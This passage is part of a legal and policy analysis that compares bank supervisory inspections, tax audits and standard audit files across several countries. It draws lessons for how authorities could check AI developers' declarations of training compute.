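- interview other people who agree to it
- enter the bank's business premises

A bank can't withhold information on grounds of professional secrecy. The ECB can also use most of these powers on companies to which a bank has outsourced work, although EU law now has a separate regime for banks' main technology suppliers.

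The ECB has no power under these articles to search homes or to seal rooms itself. If someone opposes the inspection, the national supervisor must help, including by sealing premises and records where necessary.

Articles 143 to 146 of Regulation 468/2014 set out the procedure for ECB on-site inspections. The ECB adopts a decision that states the subject and purpose of the inspection and warns the bank that obstruction is a breach. It must send the bank this decision, with the names of the inspectors, at least five working days before they arrive. It notifies the national supervisor at least a week before it notifies the bank.

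The ECB can inspect a bank without notice if "the proper conduct and efficiency of the inspection so require". It then only has to tell the national supervisor as soon as possible before the inspection starts. The regulations don't define this condition further or require evidence that the bank would destroy anything.

Five working days' notice would give an AI developer plenty of time to edit a scheduler log. The risk of tampering is smaller at a bank, because its supervisors already have years of its reports to compare with what the inspectors find. An authority auditing a developer for the first time would have no such reports, so it would have more reason to arrive unannounced.

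In countries that require a judge's approval before officials enter business premises or use force, the ECB must apply for it. The judge can do little more than check that the ECB's decision is authentic and that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the ECB why it suspects an infringement, even though the ECB doesn't need suspicion to inspect. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the ECB's file. Only the EU courts can review whether the ECB's decision was lawful.

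The ECB's fines are also better designed than the Commission's, under which obstructing a dawn raid can cost a company less than letting inspectors find the evidence. A separate regulation on ECB sanctions sets the maximum fine for breaching an ECB decision at 10% of annual turnover, or twice the profit from the breach. The ECB can also make a bank hold more capital, restrict its business or remove its directors. As a last resort it can withdraw the bank's license, which gives banks a strong reason to let inspectors in.

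### An inspection from decision to follow-up

The ECB launched 163 on-site inspections and 77 internal model investigations in 2025, according to its annual report on supervision. Internal model investigations are in-depth tests of the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. In 2024 the ECB launched 165 inspections and 78 investigations, according to the law firm PwC Legal. The numbers have hardly changed in a decade. *Key findings* (2019), from ECIIA, a European federation of internal auditors, gives about 160 inspections a year for the previous four years, or one to four per bank each year, depending on the bank's size.

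A joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff follows each large bank all year. The team requests inspections, but other people carry them out. The ECB's *Inspecting risks and operations on-site* (2018) explains that the head of the inspection works independently of the daily supervisors, under a precise mandate that the ECB's Supervisory Board approves in advance. This independence is a useful safeguard, since supervisors who have dealt with the same managers for years may have become too trusting.

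The ECB published a guide to its inspections in 2018 and was still revising it in June 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB updating supervisory guidance* (2026), the new version is due at the end of that year. Under the 2018 guide, an inspection starts with the decision to inspect and a first request for documents, which the bank answers before the inspectors arrive. At the opening meeting, the head of the inspection explains its purpose and the bank presents the relevant part of its business.

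The inspectors then request more documents and interview staff. In a walk-through, they trace one case from beginning to end, such as a loan from the customer's application to the bank's accounts, to see whether staff follow the written procedure. They also examine a sample of files in detail and recalculate some of the bank's figures from the underlying data.

A walk-through would work well for a compute declaration. An inspector could ask the engineer who prepared the figure to reproduce it from the scheduler log, showing at each step where the number came from. The hypothetical developer's engineer would have to explain why the log stops after 14.3 days, or have ready a forged log that matched every other record the inspector might ask for.

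After the on-site work, the inspectors write a draft report that grades each finding by severity. They present it to the bank at an exit meeting, and the bank can comment in writing before the inspectors complete the report. The joint supervisory team then decides what the bank must fix and discusses this with managers at a closing meeting. The bank sends an action plan, and the team monitors whether the bank carries it out.

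ECB on-site inspections take much longer than a dawn raid. *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026) reports an average of 29 weeks from the opening meeting to the final report in 2026, down from 33 in 2025, and attributes the drop to simpler procedures, new technology and a closer focus on the most important risks. The on-site phase usually lasts 4 to 16 weeks, and national authorities provide most of the inspectors. The ECB plans to use shorter, more targeted inspections more often in its 2027 program.

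Seven months would be a long wait if a developer planned to release its model within weeks. But inspectors spend much of that time judging whether a bank manages its risks well, and a compute audit could be far narrower. On-site inspections and internal model investigations accounted for almost 63% of the measures that ECB supervisors imposed or recommended in 2025, though that figure does not show whether banks made the corrections.

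### How inspectors test a bank's model

Internal model investigations are the closest thing in banking to checking a compute figure, because inspectors start with a number that a company calculated and work backward. Most of them concern credit risk, meaning the risk that borrowers won't repay. For a group of loans, the expected loss is:

EL = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank then loses, and EAD (exposure at default) is the amount outstanding. Regulators fix the formula that converts these inputs into a capital requirement, so a bank that wants a lower requirement has to change the inputs.

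An investigation usually goes roughly like this:

1. The bank sends the model's documentation, its code and the data used to estimate PD and LGD.
2. The inspectors trace the data back to the bank's loan systems, looking for missing loans, altered values and defaults that the bank did not record.
3. They run the calculation again, with the bank's code or their own, and check whether they get the same estimates.
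4. They compare the model's earlier predictions with what borrowers really did.
5. They check who at the bank tested the model independently, and whether the bank uses the model in its own lending decisions.
6. They report their findings, and the ECB approves the model, rejects it or attaches conditions, such as a higher capital requirement until the bank corrects an error.

The inspectors trace the data before repeating the calculation because the calculation alone would not reveal errors in the data. Suppose a bank has 10,000 mortgages of €200,000 each, has recorded 100 defaults in a year, and expects to lose 20% of each defaulted loan. Its probability of default (PD) is 1%, and its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.20 × €2 billion, or €4 million. Inspectors who repeat this calculation from the bank's list will get the same answer even if the list omits some defaults.

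The inspectors then examine 400 of the 9,900 mortgages that the bank considers healthy, and find four borrowers who stopped paying months ago. The bank did its arithmetic correctly but left these borrowers off its list of defaults. If the sample is typical, about 99 of the 9,900 are in default, so the true PD is about 2% and the expected loss is about €8 million.

The hypothetical developer's declaration has the same weakness. Repeating its calculations would only confirm the arithmetic, so an inspector would have to check the underlying records, as bank inspectors check loan files.

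Sampling has limits too. Four cases in a sample of 400 are compatible with about 30 to 250 hidden defaults, so the inspectors would probably want a larger sample before they raised the bank's capital requirement. The ECB now gives inspection teams guidance on sample sizes for this kind of review, according to Mercier and colleagues. Sampling also suits banks better than AI developers, because a bank that misreports defaults has probably done so in many files, and a random sample will catch a few of them. A developer may have left out a single training run, which a sample of its scheduler entries could easily miss.

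Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB tested this method on a very large scale in its Targeted Review of Internal Models. Inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirements depend, rose by about €275 billion. This is strong evidence that inspectors with access to data and code can find errors in self-reported figures that written reports had not revealed. Most of these errors probably came from weak methods or poor data, so the review is weaker evidence of how well inspectors can detect deliberate lying by a bank.

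Most internal model investigations in 2025 followed changes to existing models or checked that banks had corrected earlier problems. The ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) announced that supervisors would gradually carry out more investigations on their own initiative. Since 1 October 2026, banks have been able to introduce a major change shortly after applying for approval, and fewer changes lead to an on-site visit (Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*). Inspectors therefore have more time for models that banks have not asked them to review, but a faulty new model may be in use for a while before anyone tests it.

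### PNB Banka's challenge

When the ECB decided to inspect PNB Banka, a Latvian bank, Latvia's own authority supervised it directly because the bank was too small to count as significant. The ECB informed the bank of the inspection in a letter of 14 February 2019. The bank asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the decision (case T-275/19), but the court dismissed the action in *PNB Banka v ECB* (2022).

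The ECB can inspect less significant banks because Article 6 of Regulation 1024/2013 lets it use its investigative powers on them "at any time". Compute rules would need a similar provision for developers that claim to be below the regulatory threshold. If an authority could inspect only developers that declared training a model above 10^25 FLOP, a developer that had exceeded that threshold could avoid inspection by declaring 8 × 10^24.

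The case also confirms that the EU courts are slow. The General Court decided it on 7 December 2022, almost four years after the letter. The ECB had meanwhile declared in August 2019 that PNB Banka was failing. The bank appealed the judgment, so it has to be read together with *PNB Banka AS împotriva Băncii Centrale Europene* (2025), the Court of Justice's ruling of 1 August 2025 on the appeal (case C-99/23 P).

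A bank has few grounds for limiting an ECB inspection. It can argue that the ECB lacked the power to inspect, gave inadequate reasons or had no real need for the inspection. It can't argue, as Michelin did with partial success, that the authority had too little evidence of an infringement, because the ECB doesn't need any. But a bank can challenge the inspection decision directly, without waiting for the findings, which the Italian businesses in Italgomme could not do with their tax inspections.

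### United States examiners

Three federal agencies examine most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide the state-chartered banks between them, and the Federal Reserve also supervises banks' parent companies.

The OCC's power comes from section 481 of title 12 of the US Code. Its examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank", as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and may question its officers and agents under oath. They don't have to specify which records they want in advance, or show that a record is relevant to a suspected violation. Congress expressly gave bank examiners the kind of broad power that the Supreme Court, in American Tobacco, refused to read into the FTC's right of access to documents.

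Section 1820(d) also requires the agencies to carry out a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets. This fixed schedule removes most of the officials' discretion over whom to inspect. That discretion was the main objection of both the Strasbourg court in Italgomme and the US Supreme Court in Barlow's.

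Teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year, often in offices on the premises. They attend meetings and read internal reports as managers receive them. A resident examiner at the hypothetical developer would have noticed on the fifteenth day that the training run was still going. The arrangement would be affordable for the few developers that train very large models. The usual worry is that examiners who spend years inside one company start to adopt its views, so the agencies rotate them.

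Under US law, anyone who makes a false entry in a bank's records to deceive examiners can be imprisoned for up to 30 years, and anyone who obstructs an examination can be imprisoned for up to five years. Prosecutors must prove intent for both offenses.

The examiners' findings are confidential. A bank may not publish its own rating, even a good one, and the agencies usually resist handing examination reports to people suing the bank. A bank can also give examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from everyone else. Confidentiality makes banks more willing to talk, and AI developers with trade secrets would want the same protection. However, it also keeps investors and depositors from learning about serious problems, and outsiders can't tell whether examiners are acting on them.

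In Cuomo v. Clearing House (2009), the Supreme Court distinguished this kind of supervision from ordinary law enforcement. New York's attorney general wanted to investigate lending by national banks. The Court held that he could sue the banks for breaking state law but couldn't demand their records on his own authority, as a supervisor does, because Congress had largely reserved that role for federal officials. American law therefore allows very intrusive bank inspections, but it ties the power to a particular supervisor and to companies with a charter or deposit insurance. AI developers have neither, so Congress would have to create a comparable status before an authority could easily use similar powers over them.

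### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, had this kind of supervision and still failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company's assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when the authorities closed the bank.

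The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work in April 2023 under Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. A finding is a formal notice that the bank must correct something, and supervisors mark the most urgent ones for immediate attention.

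| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on the bank's planning for a sudden loss of deposits |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating for governance and began preparing a formal agreement to make it fix the problems |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank measured its interest rate risk |
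| March 2023 | Had not completed the agreement, or a planned downgrade for interest rate risk, when the bank failed |

The examiners had therefore identified the weaknesses that brought the bank down, although they had underestimated some of them. They noticed problems with its interest rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but issued no formal finding on that risk until November 2022. They also rated the bank's management satisfactory until 2022.

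The review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank grew so quickly that in 2021 it moved from the Federal Reserve's regional bank program to its large bank program. The new team needed time to get to know the bank, and stricter rules applied only gradually. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before drawing a conclusion. Decisions also required consensus among many people. Between 2016 and 2022, banking assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

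Silicon Valley Bank's own model showed that the bank had exceeded its limit for interest rate risk. In April 2022, instead of reducing the risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk. They had little evidence for the new assumptions. A developer could similarly lower its compute figure by claiming a lower utilization than its chips achieved. An inspector should ask for the evidence behind any assumption that brings a figure below a limit, particularly if the company recently changed that assumption.

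The bank's failure is a weak argument against using inspections to check facts, because the examiners had access to everything they needed and most of what they wrote down was correct. They failed to make the bank act on their findings, partly because they had to judge how dangerous its position might become, which reasonable people could dispute. Whether a training run used more than 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, is a question about the past with a definite answer. A compute law could attach consequences to that answer automatically, without requiring officials to agree on how worried to be. For example, the duties for models with systemic risk could apply as soon as inspectors find that the true figure exceeds the threshold.

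European supervisors have a related problem. *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends* (Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti, 2025) discusses 60 international assessments of bank supervision between 2012 and June 2023, in which on-site inspections were the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies, partly because supervisors had limited resources and inspected too rarely.

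### Lighter supervision in the United States since 2025

The American agencies have since moved toward lighter supervision. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit formal findings mainly to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The OCC also dropped its own fixed examination requirements for smaller banks from January 2026, leaving only those set by statute.

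In a statement released in November 2025, the Federal Reserve similarly told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by procedures and paperwork. Michelle Bowman, who had replaced Barr as vice chair for supervision, also told staff that the supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026, to around 350 people.

Supporters of these changes also cite Silicon Valley Bank, where they argue that examiners spent too much effort on governance and documentation while a simple, measurable financial risk was growing. The table above partly supports this argument, since the finding on interest rate risk came last. Barr, who remained on the Federal Reserve's board, warned that the changes would make it harder for examiners to act before a problem became serious.

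Both have a point. A bank with 31 open findings may well not know which matters most, and a shorter list could have put interest rate risk at the top. But the 2023 review attributed the delay partly to how much evidence examiners thought they needed, and a higher bar for findings is likely to make that worse. Weak governance can also be the first visible sign of a financial problem. Under such a standard, a compute audit would treat missing scheduler logs as only a paperwork failing, even though a developer that wanted to hide a training run would probably start by removing them.

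## Tax audits at business premises

Tax authorities have to check millions of businesses and can't get to know each one as bank supervisors do. Germany, the UK and the United States all let tax officials examine a business that they don't suspect of anything. The three countries differ in whether officials may arrive unannounced and in what happens if the business refuses to cooperate.

### Germany's cash checks

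A restaurant can leave cash sales out of its books, and an auditor who arrives three years later will have trouble finding them. Since 2018, section 146b of Germany's Fiscal Code has allowed tax officials to enter a business unannounced during normal working hours to check its cash records. Haufe's *Kassen-Nachschau*, a guide for accountants, describes this check as separate from a full tax audit and applicable even to a simple cash drawer. Officials do not have to show identification to enter areas open to customers, according to the state finance ministry of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (Finanzministerium Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, 2019).

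The business must hand over its cash records and answer questions about them, but officials may not search the premises. Under guidance from the Bundesministerium der Finanzen, the federal finance ministry, officials can scan or photograph documents and ask staff to count the cash. If the records show €900 and the till holds €1,400, some sales probably went unrecorded.

A compute inspector could do something similar by copying the scheduler log while a model is still training. In the invented case, an inspector who visited in the last 15.7 days of the run would see that it had already lasted longer than the 14.3 days the developer later declared. However, a visit on a random day of the year would have only a 4% chance of falling in that period. With twelve such visits, the chance that at least one would do so is still only about 41%.

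In Germany, a full tax audit normally begins with a written order in advance. If the records examined in a cash check give officials reason to object, they can switch to a full audit on the spot without that order, as long as they notify the business of the switch in writing. The finance ministry's guidance leaves this decision to their discretion. The Hamburg Finance Court, ruling on a check at a restaurant in September 2021, held that officials need not announce a cash check or give reasons for it (PwC Deutschland's *Voraussetzungen für den Übergang zur Außenprüfung bei einer Kassen-Nachschau* (2023)).

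This two-step design would suit compute audits. An inspector could check one cluster's scheduler log without any suspicion of wrongdoing, and go on to the developer's other clusters only if the log didn't match the electricity records. The lack of reasons is a weakness, and it was part of why the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Italian tax inspections, but a German cash check covers much less than an Italian inspection did.

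Officials can check only the records that a business keeps. Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Referentenentwurf Kassenpflicht* (2026), a draft bill from August, would require businesses with turnover above €100,000 to use a cash register from 2028. It would also move the cash check to section 146c. *Stand der Gesetzgebung* (2026), a list of pending legislation from the tax advisers' association Deutscher Steuerberaterverband, still included the bill on 3 September.

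### Britain's notice rule and its exception

Schedule 36 to the Finance Act 2008 lets officers of the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), enter business premises and inspect the premises, assets and business documents if they reasonably need to do so to check somebody's tax position. They can't enter any part of a building that is used only as a home (Ross Martin, *Tax compliance powers to inspect businesses*).

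HMRC officers normally agree a time with the business or give it at least seven days' notice. They can arrive unannounced at any reasonable time if an authorized officer, a designated HMRC official, carries out the inspection or agrees to it. For an unannounced inspection, they hand over a written notice at the start, or leave it in a prominent place if nobody in charge is present.

HMRC can also ask a tribunal to approve the inspection, and doesn't have to tell the business that it is asking. HMRC doesn't need this approval to enter, but it can penalize a business for obstructing an inspection only if the tribunal approved the inspection first. Gordon (2008), in *Before the knock*, therefore treats the approval as an advantage to HMRC.

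Even then, the penalty is £300, plus up to £60 for each further day of obstruction. An AI developer could keep inspectors out for a year for about £22,000. Schedule 36 also gives officers no power to force their way in, so this model would work for a compute audit only with much larger penalties.

### The American summons

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can issue a summons, a written order to testify or to produce any records that may be relevant to a tax investigation. If the recipient refuses, the IRS can't enforce the summons itself and has to petition a federal district court, as the US Department of Justice (1984) explained in a brief to the Supreme Court.

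The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Powell* (1964). The IRS had already examined a company's tax returns for certain years, and because the deadline had passed, it could demand more tax only if there was fraud. When the IRS summoned the company's records again, the company's president, Powell, refused to produce them until the IRS explained why it suspected fraud.

The Court held that the IRS did not need probable cause to suspect fraud. To enforce a summons, it has to show only that:

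- the investigation has a legitimate purpose
- the records may be relevant to that purpose
- the IRS does not already have the information
- the IRS has followed the required administrative steps

A company can still object that the IRS is abusing the court's process, for example to harass the company. The third condition could cause problems for a compute audit, which may need to compare the same information from two sources. A compute law should therefore let inspectors demand a cloud provider's records even if they already have the developer's.

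The IRS can also use a "John Doe" summons to find taxpayers whose names it doesn't know. A court must approve the summons before the IRS issues it, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2013), an independent office within the IRS. The IRS must show that it is investigating an identifiable group, that it has a reasonable basis for believing these people may have broken the tax laws, and that it can't readily get the information elsewhere.

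A compute authority with this power could ask a cloud company to name every customer that had rented 10,000 or more H100s for at least two weeks. Renting that many chips isn't a sign of wrongdoing, so the authority would need further evidence, such as far fewer declarations than it would expect from the number of large rentals.

| | German cash check | UK inspection | US summons |
|---|---|---|---|
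| Advance notice | None | Seven days, or none if an authorized officer agrees | A written order with a date for complying |
| Approval from outside the tax authority | None | Optional, from a tribunal | A court order to enforce it |
| What officials can do | Enter, examine cash records, ask questions | Enter, inspect assets and documents | Demand records and testimony |
| If the business refuses | Coercive fine or estimated tax | Small penalty, if the tribunal approved the inspection | Court order, then punishment for contempt |

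The estimated tax may be the most useful idea in the table. If a business won't show its records, German officials can estimate its income and tax it on the estimate. A compute authority could similarly presume that any developer refusing an inspection has exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The developer would then gain little by refusing, because it would have the same duties as if inspectors had found a hidden run above that threshold.

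### The shared server in Bergen

Tax auditors also have to handle records that belong to several companies. *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a server in Bergen that Kver owned and used along with four other companies.

In January 2003 the tax office told Bernh Larsen Holding that it would audit the company's accounts for 2001. On 9 March 2004 auditors visited its offices and demanded a copy of everything on the server. The company offered them access and the passwords but refused to provide a full copy, because the server also held other companies' documents and employees' private emails. When Kver refused too, the auditors announced that they would audit it as well.

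The companies eventually agreed to a compromise in which they handed over a backup tape from the previous month, with 112,316 files, and the tax office kept it sealed while their complaint was pending. Only a small part of the tape was relevant to the audit. Norway's tax directorate withdrew the demands against the other companies but confirmed the one against Bernh Larsen Holding. The Norwegian Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2007 by four votes to one.

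### Why the court found no violation

The Strasbourg court ruled for Norway by five votes to two. Bernh Larsen Holding didn't have its own area on the server. Its documents were in the accounts of three people, two of whom worked for a subsidiary that also served other companies. If the auditors could copy only the files the company pointed out, they would have to trust the company they were checking. If the companies had kept their files clearly separate, the auditors could have looked only at Bernh Larsen Holding's.

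The court also considered a tax audit less serious than a criminal search. No judge had approved the copying in advance, but Norwegian law limited the auditors to documents relevant to the company's tax, and the court found the safeguards against abuse adequate:

- the company had known about the audit for a year, and its representatives were present when the auditors demanded the copy
- the tape went into a sealed envelope as soon as the companies complained
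- the companies could attend the opening of the envelope and the review
- the auditors had to write a report and give the company a copy
- the auditors would delete the copy, and all traces of it on their computers, after the review

Some of these safeguards were weaker than they sound. The companies' representative could watch the auditors work but not see the screen, which might have shown another company's documents. Despite the seal, tax officials helped the police read the tape in early 2006 for a separate fraud investigation, for which the police had a judge's order.

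The two dissenting judges accepted that auditors could review the whole server but did not accept that they could take a copy away. The law mentioned only a "review" of company archives, and Norway's parliament had deliberately removed a power of seizure in 1984. The dissenters also noted that refusing to cooperate could in theory lead to two years in prison, whereas the majority had described the consequences as purely administrative. In their view, the auditors could have achieved the same thing by inspecting the server on site.

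The dissenting judges also objected that no law regulated how the auditors should keep and destroy the copy. This seems to be their best point, because the majority relied on the Norwegian Supreme Court's understanding that the tax office would delete everything. A compute law could easily set a deadline for deletion. The argument for staying on site is less convincing for training logs, because inspectors may need weeks to analyze them.

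In April 2026 a committee of the Norwegian Supreme Court ruled, by two votes to one, that tax auditors may also copy personal phones that are likely to contain business information (Raa and Matre, in *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones*). Norway is not in the EU, so the Court of Justice's stricter rule for competition authorities does not bind it.

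### From a shared server to a cloud machine

The Bergen server resembles a cloud machine, which one company owns and many others rent. A log of everything run on it would include an AI developer's training jobs alongside other customers' jobs. Under the reasoning in Bernh Larsen, inspectors could copy the whole log if they couldn't separate the developer's entries without relying on the developer.

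They would seldom need to, because the provider bills each customer separately and could extract the developer's entries itself. Where the developer's records are separate, the judgment also supports limiting inspectors to those records.

The Bergen companies, which shared an address and some administrative staff, had chosen to mix their files, and the court counted that against them. A hospital that rents chips on the same machine as an AI developer has no say in how the provider stores its logs, so the comparison is also less favorable to inspectors on this point. The hospital wouldn't know that inspectors had copied its data, so it couldn't complain or be present when the copy was opened. The provider would have to object on its behalf, or an independent person could remove other customers' data before inspectors read the log.

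### The Danish audit experiment

Cloud records are also useful because the developer didn't write them. The best evidence for the value of such records comes from a Danish experiment reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the other half.

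The researchers compared two kinds of income. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish tax authority, so it can check the taxpayer's figures against theirs. For other income, such as earnings from self-employment, it often has only the taxpayer's word. The working paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2010), gives these results:

| Type of income | Share of all income | Evasion rate |
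|---|---|---|
| Reported by a third party | 95% | 0.3% |
| Reported only by the taxpayer | 5% | 37% |

On these figures, people evaded tax on about 2% of all income, and nearly nine-tenths of the evaded income came from the 5% of income that no third party reported. The NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the study, attributes the low overall rate more to third-party reporting than to honesty. The true rates may be higher, because even a thorough audit can miss cash income that left no record.

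In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) randomized audits but not income type. The self-employed may differ from employees in other ways, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% doesn't measure exactly how much third-party reporting reduces evasion. The randomized part of the experiment shows that audits and letters threatening them led people to declare more self-reported income, especially when the letter stated a high probability of an audit.

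A compute law could require chip sellers to report their sales directly to the authority, and cloud companies to report large rentals. This would make it much harder for a developer to lie about how many chips it had or how long it rented them. If the hypothetical developer had rented its cluster, the authority would see a 30-day rental of 16,384 H100s next to a declaration of 14.3 days.

The developer would then probably lie about something that no third party reports. It could claim that the chips had spent the other 15.7 days on exempt research, or understate their utilization. These claims are equivalent to self-reported income, and inspectors would have to check them against the developer's own logs. A developer that owns its data center could also lie about how long it used the chips, because no cloud company would report it.

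## Tax access to company systems and standard audit files

German tax auditors have less freedom with a company's server than the Norwegian auditors had in Bergen. They can read records on the company's computers or have its staff extract the records they need, but they may not copy the records themselves. Many other countries require a standard audit file, which is a company's accounting data exported in a format the tax authority prescribes.

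### Three ways to read a German company's records

Section 147(6) of Germany's Fiscal Code lets auditors read electronic records in three ways during a tax audit. The finance ministry sets out the details in the GoBD, its rules on keeping electronic books and giving auditors access to them.

| Mode | Who operates the system | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The auditor | Read-only use of the company's own system |
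| Indirect access | The company's staff | The results of queries that the auditor specifies |
| Data handover | The company's staff | An export to analyze with audit software |

Auditors can combine these modes, according to an older ministry FAQ hosted by the software company ELO. The audited company must provide staff to help and must pay for running the queries.

The current rules on exports come from the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Grundsätze zur ordnungsmäßigen Führung und Aufbewahrung von Büchern, Aufzeichnungen und Unterlagen* (2024), an amendment in force since April 2024. An export must be machine-readable and include the links between tables, so that an auditor can trace an invoice to the customer and the payment. The tax office can ask for the export before the audit starts, but auditors are not allowed to download data from the company's system or copy its backups.

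A company that makes its own export can leave entries out. An auditor can check for this by comparing a few entries in the live system with the export. An inspector could do the same with a developer's scheduler log, although the comparison would not reveal any edits the developer made to the log before exporting it.

German companies also have time to prepare. In May 2026 the federal government sent new audit rules to the upper house of parliament for approval (Bundesregierung 2026). Under these rules, four weeks' notice is appropriate for large businesses and two weeks for others, unless notice would endanger the purpose of the audit.

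### What auditors can demand and where they can keep it

German tax auditors can demand only records that the law requires the company to keep. A court applied this limit to a business that kept simplified accounts, rejecting tax officials' argument that a business must hand over any electronic data it has (IWW's *Betriebsprüfung*). In 2021 the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, ruled that a demand ignoring this limit was unlawful, according to PwC's *Aufforderung zur Überlassung eines Datenträgers nach "GDPdU" zur Betriebsprüfung*. Under such a rule, a developer could refuse to hand over a scheduler log unless a compute law required it to keep one.

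The Federal Fiscal Court (Bundesfinanzhof) returned to the question in April 2025 in *(E-)Mails als vorzulegende Handels- und Geschäftsbriefe*. A tax office wanted a company's emails about an agreement with another company in the same group, including emails about the prices they charged each other. The court upheld the demand and ruled that the tax office didn't have to name employees or search terms, because it couldn't know which emails existed. The company objected to the time and cost but gave no details. The court considered the company responsible for organizing its data so that auditors could see the relevant part without the rest.

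The company decides first which emails are relevant to tax, a right that Baker McKenzie's *Germany* (2025) calls the "right of first qualification". The tax office also wanted an "overall journal" that would have included information about irrelevant emails. The Bundesfinanzhof, Germany's highest tax court, rejected this demand because the company would have had to create the journal specially and no law entitled the tax office to it.

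This limit would be a serious problem for a compute audit, which has to look for omitted runs. A scheduler log already exists, so the developer wouldn't have to create anything, but the log also covers exempt research. A compute law should therefore give inspectors an explicit right to the complete log.

The rules on where auditors keep exported data have loosened. In 2021 the court required data from people with a professional duty of secrecy, such as lawyers, to stay at the business or the tax office. Section 147(7), a later addition to the Fiscal Code, lets officials process and store exported data on mobile devices wherever they are working. They must delete it once the tax decisions resulting from the audit are final, so a company's accounts may stay on an official's laptop for years if the company disputes its tax bill.

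### Penalties for withholding data

Since 2025, German tax offices have had a new penalty for companies that delay an audit. The tax office can issue a formal demand six months after ordering the audit, but under the federal government's rules it must normally have asked twice already. If the company still hasn't complied a month after the demand, it owes €75 for each day of delay, up to 150 days. For large companies and repeated delays, the tax office can add up to €25,000 a day, or €3.75 million over the full 150 days. An older penalty of €2,500 to €250,000 for refusing data access remains available.

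A large AI developer could afford all of this. The more serious consequence may be that officials stop relying on the company's books. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen explains that officials must normally base the tax on accounts that follow the rules, but not if the company fails to provide its data through a required digital interface. They can then estimate its income, as they can when a business refuses a cash check.

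These interfaces cover payroll and cash registers. For the rest of a company's accounts, Germany has only a voluntary standard for describing an export. The standard doesn't determine what the export contains, so an auditor may have to work out a new set of tables at each company.

### The OECD's standard audit file

The OECD designed the Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T) so that auditors could run the same tests on any company's accounts. It published the first version in May 2005, and its *Guidance for the Standard Audit File* (2010) describes the second. SAF-T uses XML, a text format that labels each piece of data.

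| Part of the file | What it contains |
|---|---|
| General ledger | The company's accounting entries |
| Accounts receivable | Customers, invoices to them and their payments |
| Accounts payable | Suppliers, their invoices and payments to them |
| Fixed assets | Equipment and other long-term property, with its depreciation |
| Inventory | Products and their movements in and out of stock |

A compute inspector would probably start with the audit file's fixed-asset records, which should list any chips the developer bought. Invoices for rented chips would be in accounts payable, but the file wouldn't show what any of the chips ran.

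Each file starts with a header. In Luxembourg's version, the header identifies the accounting software and the criteria the company used to select the data (AED's *FAIA version 2.01 full version* (2013)). Without the criteria, an auditor could mistake a file covering one division for the accounts of the whole company.

The OECD's design includes some automatic checks for completeness, such as whether every customer an invoice refers to is also in the customer list. These checks may fail simply because an auditor asked for only part of the data. Companies may enter "not available" in a required field if their software doesn't record the information, so a file can pass the format check with important facts missing.

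The OECD expected the standard audit file to let auditors do some or all of their work remotely. Auditors may still need the original invoices and receipts, because the file contains only what the company entered.

### Filing on request or every month

Some countries make companies submit a standard audit file on a schedule, some ask for it only during an audit, and others require only software that can export it (Lookuptax's *SAF-T*). Portugal, the earliest of the four countries below, made the file compulsory in 2008. The starting years for the other three come from VATCalc, a tax software company.

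| Country | Since | When companies file |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 2008 | Invoice data every month since 2013, accounts on request |
| France | 2014 | At an audit |
| Poland | 2016 | Records for value-added tax (VAT) every month, most other records on request |
| Norway | 2020 | On request |

France uses its own format, the *fichier des écritures comptables* (FEC). It is a single list of accounting entries, usually with 18 columns, and has no separate tables for customers or stock. Since 2017, French officials have been able to use this file to audit a company from their own offices.

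Poland's monthly file replaced the separate VAT return in October 2020. Other countries, including Romania and Denmark, have since adopted versions of SAF-T, and Bulgaria is phasing it in from 2026 (VATupdate's *Countries Implementing OECD's SAF-T (Standard Audit File for Tax)* (2025)).

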